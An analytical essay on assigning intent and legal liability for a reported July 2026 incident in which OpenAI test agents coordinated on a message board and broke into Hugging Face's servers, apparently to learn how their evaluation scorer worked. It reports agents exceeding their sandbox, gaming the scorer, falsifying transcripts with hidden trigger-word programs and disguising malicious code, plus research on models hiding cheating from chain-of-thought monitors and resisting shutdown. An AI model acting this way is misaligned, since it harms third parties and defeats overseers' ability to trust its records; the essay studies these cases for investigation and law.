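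Often no single reason is enough to make an agent act. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if she could have only one of these. Their full definition counts all three as intended, but not the charity newsletter she also receives. So if an investigator removes one suspected motive in an experiment and the behaviour continues, that motive may still have been one of several.

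The definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which an outsider cannot see. Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour, but they prove that the two match only for an agent that always finds the best action, even when conditions change. The July agents fell far short of that standard, as their mistake about the scorer is enough to show.

### Putting a number on it

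*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what the system does. The paper compares two predictions of a system's choices. The first assumes that the system pursues the goal with a fixed level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible, and the second assumes that it chooses purely at random. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the first prediction does when the level of skill is set to fit the system's choices as closely as possible.

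For example, a mouse can see which of two squares holds the cheese and goes to it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. Its average score, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's result is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also get 0.19, because its behaviour is just as far from chance.

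In a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues found that the measure fell as behaviour became more random. It also fell as the goal became easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. By that reasoning, the attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of some goal, because a random series of commands would almost never have ended with control of a company's servers.

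The measure is less useful for identifying which goal a system was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues proved that when a system can reach its goal only through some intermediate step, it will appear at least as directed towards the step as towards the goal. An agent that wants information about a scorer only in order to pass may therefore look exactly like one that wants the information for its own sake. The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator thinks to measure, so a low score may only mean that the investigator left out the right one.

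Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designed a measure for investigating accidents. It compares the system with others that could have been in its place:

intention quotient = (observed − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Each term is a probability of reaching a given outcome, such as a collision. "Observed" is the probability given how the system actually chooses its actions, and the other two are the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable system could achieve. If the highest is 0.82, the lowest is 0.02 and the observed figure is 0.62, the quotient is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. The denominator, here 0.80, is called agency and measures how much the system's choices could change the probability of the outcome.

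In the thesis's own trial, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, provided that agency was at least 0.5. Cano Córdoba calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. The example above just reaches the upper threshold. If even the most careful realistic system would have had a 0.42 chance of causing the outcome, the quotient would fall to 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5 and agency to 0.40. The evidence would then be inconclusive, although the system behaved in exactly the same way. The result therefore depends heavily on who decides which systems are comparable.

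The trial simulated a car hitting a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18 because even a careful driver might have hit someone on that road. So the method generated variations, such as a drier road or a clear view, and calculated what the car would have done in each. It then did the same for two other drivers.

| How the simulated driver was designed | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Result |
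|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hit the pedestrian if it got the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| To ignore the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| To drive cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The results match the designs, which is encouraging, although the same person devised both. The reckless driver's middling score is also useful, because someone indifferent to accidents behaves differently from someone trying to cause one. The method can still go wrong when a system has false beliefs. A car that misreads "30" as "80" on speed signs will appear to speed on purpose, but only where the limit is 30.

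Even this simple street scene took about 120,000 possible states to model. Nobody has a comparable model of OpenAI's network, Hugging Face's servers and 1,200 agents sending messages to one another, so nobody can calculate an intention quotient for the events of July. Investigators can still use the formulas to decide what evidence to look for.

Chiappetta and Mahari propose a rougher alternative, the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators rate a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then average the ratings. They could apply the test to almost any system. But a system rated 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, even though a system that foresees nothing hardly intends its results. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has yet validated the test.

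### What a chain of thought can show

An agent's written reasoning can be evidence of its goals, but it often leaves out things that influenced its behavior. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let the models cheat. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

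Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) why a model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence, even though it may sometimes be a rationalisation. A model can use a hint about the answer without mentioning it in its reasoning. But if a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, those steps have to appear in the text, and it is much harder for the model to hide what it is doing.

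Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its goals. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report penalising a model for writing about cheating. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer ever rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

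These experiments used much weaker models than July's, but the distinction between working and rationalising still applies. A break-in that takes days and hundreds of coordinated steps requires written planning, so the July transcripts are good evidence of what the agents planned, including which server they meant to enter and what they hoped to find there. The transcripts are weaker evidence of why an agent joined, because it might join after seeing hundreds of others do so and then write that it needed information about the scorer.

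### Reruns and training records

Rerunning a system with one condition changed can settle questions that reading its reasoning leaves open. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models had disabled a script that was about to shut them down in the middle of a task. Many readers interpreted this as self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with an added instruction that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Their earlier resistance apparently came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority. Palisade found other models that interfered even when told not to, so this ambiguity does not explain every case.

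After the July attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The conditions of the July test therefore mattered a great deal, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which made the difference. It also does not identify the agents' goal, because an instruction can stop a model from acting on a goal without removing the goal.

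The best experiment for identifying the agents' goal in July would be to tell them that the scorer only checked the flag. If they had attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, most would then submit the flag they already had and stop, but if they wanted something else from the servers, they would carry on. METR could not run this experiment because it had no access to the main research model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either. Even if they had access, rerunning one agent would not reproduce the effects of hundreds of agents influencing one another.

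In the July run, some agents had tasks that OpenAI's models could solve and others did not. Nearly all of the discussion on the message board concerned tasks that no model had ever solved. This accidental comparison suggests that being stuck led the agents to use the board, but it is weaker evidence than a proper experiment because the unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways too.

Training records can show where a behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that two kinds of behaviour had become more common as the run went on. One was probing the test infrastructure, for example by searching for hidden files or evaluation code. The other was sharing data with other agents through channels OpenAI had not approved. This makes it unlikely that the July behaviour was a one-off. But OpenAI had tuned the monitoring software it used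 for this search to catch behaviour like that seen in July, and METR's agreement did not allow METR to check how the behaviour arose.

A system can also learn to seek something other than what its developer rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and they rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. An investigator with only the training records would have taken the coin to be the agent's goal, because it became clear that the agent had learned to go right only when the coin was moved.

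### METR's investigation

The three investigators spread their six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed on seven questions with the company:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed

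OpenAI asked for the last question. The question is fair, but the company might also welcome an answer that partly blames a test others designed.

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing the attack but not for estimating how common the behaviour was. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected only because they mentioned the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board.

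Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so nobody could read them all. The investigators used AI analysts to search and summarise them, with about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the two models in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and worried that their summaries were too charitable. METR caught the analysts making mistakes but never noticed them lying, though it could not rule that out.

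The transcripts were also a problem because the agents, expecting an automated scorer to read them, developed a way to falsify the record of their own commands. A hidden program inserted false output whenever a command contained a chosen trigger word. Later versions could run a different command from the one shown in the transcript. METR found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of them were small, obvious tests, and an agent had to take visible steps to set up the program. METR acknowledged that a subtler forgery would have been harder to find.

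METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it was not wholly independent. OpenAI used its right to redact to limit METR to quoting thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so METR paraphrased the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR admitted in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but said it stood by its conclusions. This pressure seems more likely to have softened the language than to have changed the counts.

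### What the agents were after

METR had its AI analyst sort the motives of 100 agents. The analyst classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most agents were assigned both motives. When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

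In July, OpenAI wrote that a model had sought "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation", which could mean solutions or information about the scorer. In August, OpenAI gave more weight to solutions and treated the agents' beliefs about the scorer as a reason they persisted.

Most of the agents already had the correct flag, but this is weaker evidence against OpenAI's emphasis on stealing solutions than it first appears. A flag only proves success, so an agent that expected the scorer to check its method could still have used a solution, which is a working method of attack. METR's better argument is that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no solution to steal. Records of earlier attempts would still have been useful to them because the records might show how the scorer had judged other agents.

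The agents' actions also support METR's view, and this evidence does not depend on interpreting a chain of thought. On 9 July, two days before the break-in, some agents began to set traps for the scorer. These were small scripts that would send a message to the board when something read the file containing the flag. An agent that set a trap would be gone by the time the trap went off, and it risked failing its own task if the script malfunctioned. The traps did not help agents find solutions, so they make sense only if the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked.

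The agent that invented the traps later deleted its own, minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that a related trick carried perhaps a 20% risk of failing its task and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. So this agent prioritized passing its own task, while others gave up their chances of passing to help the group. It is fair to say that the agents wanted information about the scorer, but they did not all want it for the same reason.

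METR also looked for deception. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and every case METR saw was aimed at the automated scorer. Agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks at Hugging Face and OpenAI, but seldom discussed hiding from people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge", apparently to make it look harmless.

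This finding is less secure than the one about the scorer because it rests on an AI analyst not finding something and on agents not writing something down. An agent does not need much reasoning to choose a bland label. METR can still support the claim that concealment from humans, unlike fooling the scorer, was not a large shared project, because a project of that size would have left behind messages, assignments and failed experiments.

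### The sceptical case

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warned against reading too much into this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Ape researchers reported striking exchanges with their animals, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied or followed the trainers' prompts. Summerfield's team saw similar weaknesses in AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions and a readiness to describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

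Much of what the public knows about the July agents comes from anecdotes. An AI analyst picked most of the examples, and it tended to side with its subjects. Excited messages in capital letters are memorable whether or not they are typical. METR's loosely checked count of motives is better than an anecdote, but the figure of 97 would be more informative alongside the same count for agents that did not join the attack. Agents all over the board were discussing the scorer, so almost any of them might have received that label.

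Many individual agents may well have joined the attack because others were joining. More than 90% of the agents active on the board took part once it was under way, and 25 of the 100 that METR examined had received a direct assignment. But this simpler explanation does not account for why the first agents went to Hugging Face, or why the group had spent the previous two days on other ways to fool the scorer.

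The July incident also differs from the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, in which researchers typically set up a scenario and interpreted a model's response to it. Nobody designed the message board or the attack as a test of scheming, and Hugging Face recorded the intrusion on its own systems before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The sceptics' objections are therefore much stronger against claims that the agents were loyal or altruistic than against the claim that they were trying to get a passing score.

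### Records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction on a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. The paper lists what an investigator needs to tell these apart: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases seldom contain any of this, because much of it is confidential, so the paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

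| Record | What it helps to establish | What investigators had for July |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including prompts and chain of thought | What the agent was told, planned and did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps and none with times for individual actions |
| System documentation | What training rewarded, and whether it shaped the written reasoning | OpenAI's own account; outside METR's remit |
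| Access to the system | Whether the behaviour changes when one condition does | No access to the main model |
| Information about tools | What the agent could reach, and whether its own logs are accurate | A copy of the message board, made on 20 July |

The events of July suggest two additions to the list. First, some logs should be kept where the agents cannot reach them, so that investigators can check transcripts the agents could have falsified. Hugging Face's server records served that purpose for part of the attack. Second, developers should preserve whatever they shut down. OpenAI reported that it kept the storage of the package service it took offline on 5 July, which may hold evidence of how the first message board developed. It has also quarantined the research model. As long as the model exists, investigators could put it in a secure sandbox, tell it that the scorer checks only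 the flag, and see whether it stops there.

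## Can a court find intent when no person ordered the act?

Rerunning the quarantined model might show what goal the July agents were pursuing, but it would not give a prosecutor anyone to charge, because AI systems are property in law and have no legal standing of their own. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that an AI agent can perform the outward act of a crime, such as entering a protected computer, but cannot have the guilty mind (mens rea) that most crimes also require. A prosecutor has to show that a person had this mental state, or that a company had it through its people.

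### The ladder of mental states

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many US states have borrowed from, defines four guilty states of mind. The table gives its definitions as they apply to the result of an action. In each example, a developer's test agents break into another company.

| Mental state | The person's attitude to the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She consciously aims to bring it about | She trains the agents to break in because she wants the company's data |
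| Knowledge | She is aware that it is practically certain | She wants only a measurement, but every earlier run ended in a break-in and she has changed nothing |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | An engineer tells her the agents have been getting out onto the internet, and she carries on to meet a deadline |
| Negligence | She is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it | She never opens the alerts that would have told her |

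For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave. The two differ in whether the person was aware of the risk. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced a state lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. That phrase could describe either mental state, because someone who ignored a sign may have been reckless, but someone who missed it was at most negligent.

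In civil cases, American courts often treat knowing that a result will follow like acting with the purpose of causing it. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit down. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could be liable for battery without wanting to hurt her if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

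That rule could apply too broadly. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents may be certain that one of them will eventually cause damage, just as a carmaker is certain that somebody will die in one of its cars. The American Law Institute's current summary of injury law therefore suggests limiting the rule to harm that the defendant knows will happen to a particular person or a small group in one place, so a general expectation of harm would not be enough.

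Courts also treat some people as knowing a fact because they deliberately avoided learning it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

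OpenAI's failure to run its chain-of-thought monitor on the July tests doesn't meet that standard by itself, because people leave monitors off for many reasons, such as to save money or by mistake. An email in which someone wrote "don't turn it on, we won't like what we find" would be stronger evidence that the standard was met.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its clauses on unauthorised access and damage combine different mental states.

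| Clause | What the defendant must do | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | None required |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly access a protected computer without authorisation to further a fraud | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program or command | Intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessness about damage |
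| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | None required, if damage and loss result |

The recklessness clause, (a)(5)(B), looks like the natural fit for July, but it still requires intentional access. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest that a prosecutor could use the clause against a company that tests a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks. They have a fair case that this would be reckless, but in that clause "recklessly" applies only to the damage. It was written for someone like a curious intruder who deliberately breaks into a hospital's server and accidentally crashes it.

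A developer whose agents break in without her knowledge is in the opposite position. She may have been reckless about the access itself, but no clause in the table covers reckless access. Congress left that gap on purpose. The law punished "knowing" access until 1986, when Congress changed the word to "intentional". The Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless".

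Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support of their theory, but in both the defendant chose to access the computers. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers across the internet. He had written it to enter other people's machines by guessing passwords and exploiting security flaws. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent out a software update that allegedly damaged its customers' cars, though it did not want the damage. Schneier's comparison of the events of July with the Morris worm works in that both were experiments that got out of hand, but OpenAI had aimed its agents at software inside a sandbox, not at other people's machines.

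The lawyers also advise companies to write down their reasons before they relax a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness. However, the analysis can also help prove the charge, because a memo that describes the danger of a break-in and then approves the test anyway is good evidence that somebody was aware of the risk.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, describes three situations. A user may tell an agent to hack or give it a vague goal that predictably leads to hacking, or the agent may do something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. The July case fits none of them well. OpenAI's instructions were specific and pointed away from Hugging Face, but some of its staff had already seen agents get around their limits. The firm accepts that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could change how a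 court sees the third situation. Such evidence would make it easier to infer that somebody knew of the risk, but a prosecutor would still need to prove it.

A civil case shows that an agent's autonomy matters little when the company's own knowledge is clear. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission, and alleged that this continued after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, focusing on the continued access after that warning, and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal when Alston & Bird described the case in July. OpenAI had received no such warning about Hugging Face before the attack.

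### What Ohm and the former prosecutors concluded

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Johnson (2026) quoted the remark in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* as a summary of the case for holding the companies liable.

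Ohm's substitution fairly describes the acts. It might even understate OpenAI's difficulty, because an American company can be guilty of what an employee does against its instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though it had told the employee not to take part in the illegal boycott. If the July agents had been staff, the limits in their prompt would probably not have protected OpenAI. However, replacing an AI agent with an employee also adds a human mind, which is what a prosecutor lacks. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported Ohm saying that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for the most serious harms.

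For the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) interviewed several former Justice Department officials, who were mostly doubtful about charges. Kiran Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had meant to break into anyone's network. Even if an agent acts intentionally, he said, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, was more open to a case. He said prosecutors had statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of one after substantial damage. If he meant the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access. Sid Mody, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said the approach could go "a bunch of different ways".

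Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under the Act as it stands. The department's policy supports his view, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. They would therefore need to find someone at OpenAI who knew between 10 and 13 July that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

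Kash Patel, the FBI director, favored an even stricter standard. When Senator Josh Hawley asked him about the hacks in September, he suggested that the bureau should concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That includes a developer who wants the data, which is the highest level of intent, but excludes one who is practically certain that her test will cause a break-in and runs it anyway. Patel cited limited resources and said it would be wrong to punish people who had built something lawfully if a criminal then altered it. That worry is reasonable but doesn't apply to what happened in July, when no criminal had altered anything. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less restrictive, promising to investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law".

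Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an accident could plead ignorance, because after three or four accidents everyone knows what the models can do. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had admitted by November to losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing.

Kajunju's argument is much stronger for future incidents than for the July attack. Some of the other break-ins happened before July but came to light only later, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time. Even for future incidents, knowing that a model can hack a company is awareness of a risk, which becomes knowledge in the criminal sense only when a break-in is practically certain. The 80 incidents are weaker evidence of near certainty if they came from millions of runs. A prosecutor would need to know how often the same setup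 had led to the same result.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company can only know things through people, so the inquiry starts with OpenAI's staff. Some of them had seen agents reach the internet in May or move through OpenAI's own network in June, but neither is the same as breaking into someone else's servers. These warnings could support a finding that individuals were reckless, if they saw the danger to outsiders and dismissed it. They do not show that anyone knew of the intrusion at Hugging Face or wanted it.

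Looking for one guilty employee can also lead prosecutors to the wrong person. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, as Mukherjee and Chang recount, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The closest equivalent at OpenAI would be the on-call staff, who may have had no say in how the company designed the test or whether it used its monitoring software.

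Another route is the innocent-agent doctrine, which applies when someone commits a crime through a person who is not to blame. If a man has a child deliver a poisoned cake, the law treats the man as the poisoner. Federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A court could easily extend this idea to AI agents, or call them tools, and either approach would be enough to convict a developer who trains agents to steal data. But the doctrine transfers only the act from the child to the man. The man must have the guilty mind himself, so a court could not use the doctrine to convict a developer who did not know the agents would cause harm.

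In a 1909 railway case, the US Supreme Court allowed companies to be convicted for their employees' crimes, reasoning that the intent of an employee acting within the job could count as the company's. The rule usually requires at least one employee with the necessary state of mind, but some courts have combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report it. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, so if one employee understood the reporting rule and another saw the withdrawals, the bank knew both.

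This theory of collective knowledge seems to fit OpenAI, where the May team and the June team each knew part of what happened. Taken together, the company knew that its agents could reach the internet, had taken control of an internal service and were coordinating in secret. That knowledge is damaging, but it does not include the fact that agents had entered Hugging Face. Combining what different employees knew can show that a company had all the information it needed to see a risk, which supports recklessness or negligence. Even in the bank case, the jury had to find separately that the bank had acted wilfully. Other courts distrust the method. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected it in a 2010 fraud case because it could make a company liable when no employee knew that anything was wrong.

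In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court looked at the programmer's state of mind. Both companies used software that traded cryptocurrency with little human involvement. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's trading platform left almost no offers in the market. B2C2's program used its built-in fallback price for an empty market and sold ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

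Quoine argued that B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, but no person at B2C2 knew the price when its computer program made the trades. The majority of the Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not expected to exploit anyone's error with it, so Quoine lost on that point. Lord Mance, a British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

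The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Its programmer had written the rule that set the price, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking when he wrote it. Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule telling agents to leave notes in a package service or look for credentials. These habits came out of training, and the developers never decided on them. The majority's approach could still be useful because it covers what people learn while the program is running. An engineer who watched the message board on 11 July and let the agents continue would be in a much worse position than one who was asleep. Lord Mance's approach would cover more developers, but only by judging them on what a sensible person would have realised instead of what they knew, which is close to negligence.

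### Inferring intent from the system's goal

If the developers' own thoughts reveal so little, perhaps a court could learn something from the agents' behavior. Operational Agency, a proposal Mukherjee and Chang published in March 2026, four months before the attack, would have courts use an AI system's behavior as evidence of how blameworthy the people behind it were. The system's goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A diagram of cause and effect would then help courts divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

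Mukherjee and Chang illustrate the problem with a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can point out that the request was lawful, and the developer can point out that the product is a general-purpose tool. One solution would be to make the system a legal person, but Mukherjee and Chang worry that this would give the humans a new way to avoid responsibility. They prefer to leave the system without legal status and examine the choices people made.

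Mukherjee and Chang justify inferring a developer's intent from its system's goal partly by describing modern AI as the product of "processes optimized for reward signals aligned with human decision-making patterns". But this inference is unreliable under reward hacking, because the goal the system pursues is not the one its developer wanted. A court that took the July agents' goal as a proxy for OpenAI's intent would conclude that the company wanted to break into another company to learn how its own scorer worked, even though OpenAI already knew that. Looking at what the training rewarded wouldn't help either, because a system can learn a different goal, as Langosco's coin-game agents did.

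An agent's goal-directedness also doesn't show whether its developer wanted Hugging Face's data or only a measurement. The agent could leave identical logs in both cases, even though the two developers may have very different levels of culpability.

A defender could reply that Operational Agency is a way of handling evidence, so a developer can still show that the system's goal was not the one the developer intended. This reply is good but limited. An observed goal can also become evidence against a developer over time. If OpenAI's staff had noticed that training was rewarding agents for cheating, and had kept the reward because it raised scores, they would have accepted the cheating. But then the case would rest on what the staff saw and did, as it would have without Operational Agency.

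The other two measures seem more promising. People choose a system's safety design, so the missing filters and the unused monitor are direct evidence of human decisions, though they bear on care more than on intent. An agent's predictions are weaker evidence, because its developer did not make them. When an agent wrote that Hugging Face was outside what the user had authorised, nobody was reading its output, though anyone who had been would have learned this.

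### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST is asking for a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages.

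LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the central allegation is that the company "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something to access them. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced harmful code. The California law is easier to use than the federal one because a plaintiff must prove knowledge but not intention, and because "causes to be accessed" plainly covers a defendant who did not access the system directly. In California's criminal code, "knowingly" means knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person realises that the act is illegal.

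LASST still has to show that OpenAI knew the relevant facts, and which facts those are depends on how the court reads the sentence. If OpenAI only needed to know that it was running agents that were getting out onto the internet, the warnings of May and June would help LASST considerably. If it needed to know that the agents were accessing a computer *without permission*, those warnings probably aren't enough. The stricter reading is more natural because "knowingly" comes directly before "and without permission accesses". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST as arguing that OpenAI failed to rein in agents it knew were running amok. Even if this is true, it shows that OpenAI knew about the agents' earlier conduct, not about the break-in.

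LASST also quotes the agents' reasoning and METR's finding that some of them recognised their conduct as out of scope and unethical. If the agents' knowledge counted as OpenAI's, LASST would be close to winning its case. LASST argues in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." Its best support for linking the agents' knowledge to OpenAI is AB 316, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

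But AB 316 only removes a defence, and the plaintiff still has to prove its claim. OpenAI cannot argue that the agents caused the harm and the company did not, but it can still argue that it did not know, because that denies part of the claim. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the company whose servers the agents entered is not a party. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action.

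LASST therefore has to show an injury of its own. It could not sue under the computer crime law, which reserves that right for the owners and lessees of affected computers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This argument has some precedent in a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, which allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to one of the insurer's policies.

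OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". It has not said publicly which part of the claim it would contest first, though LASST's standing and the word "knowingly" are the obvious candidates. As of early December 2026, the case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on either point.

Even if LASST wins, it might achieve less than it hopes. The order it requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack while it was happening, an identical attack next year might not violate the order.

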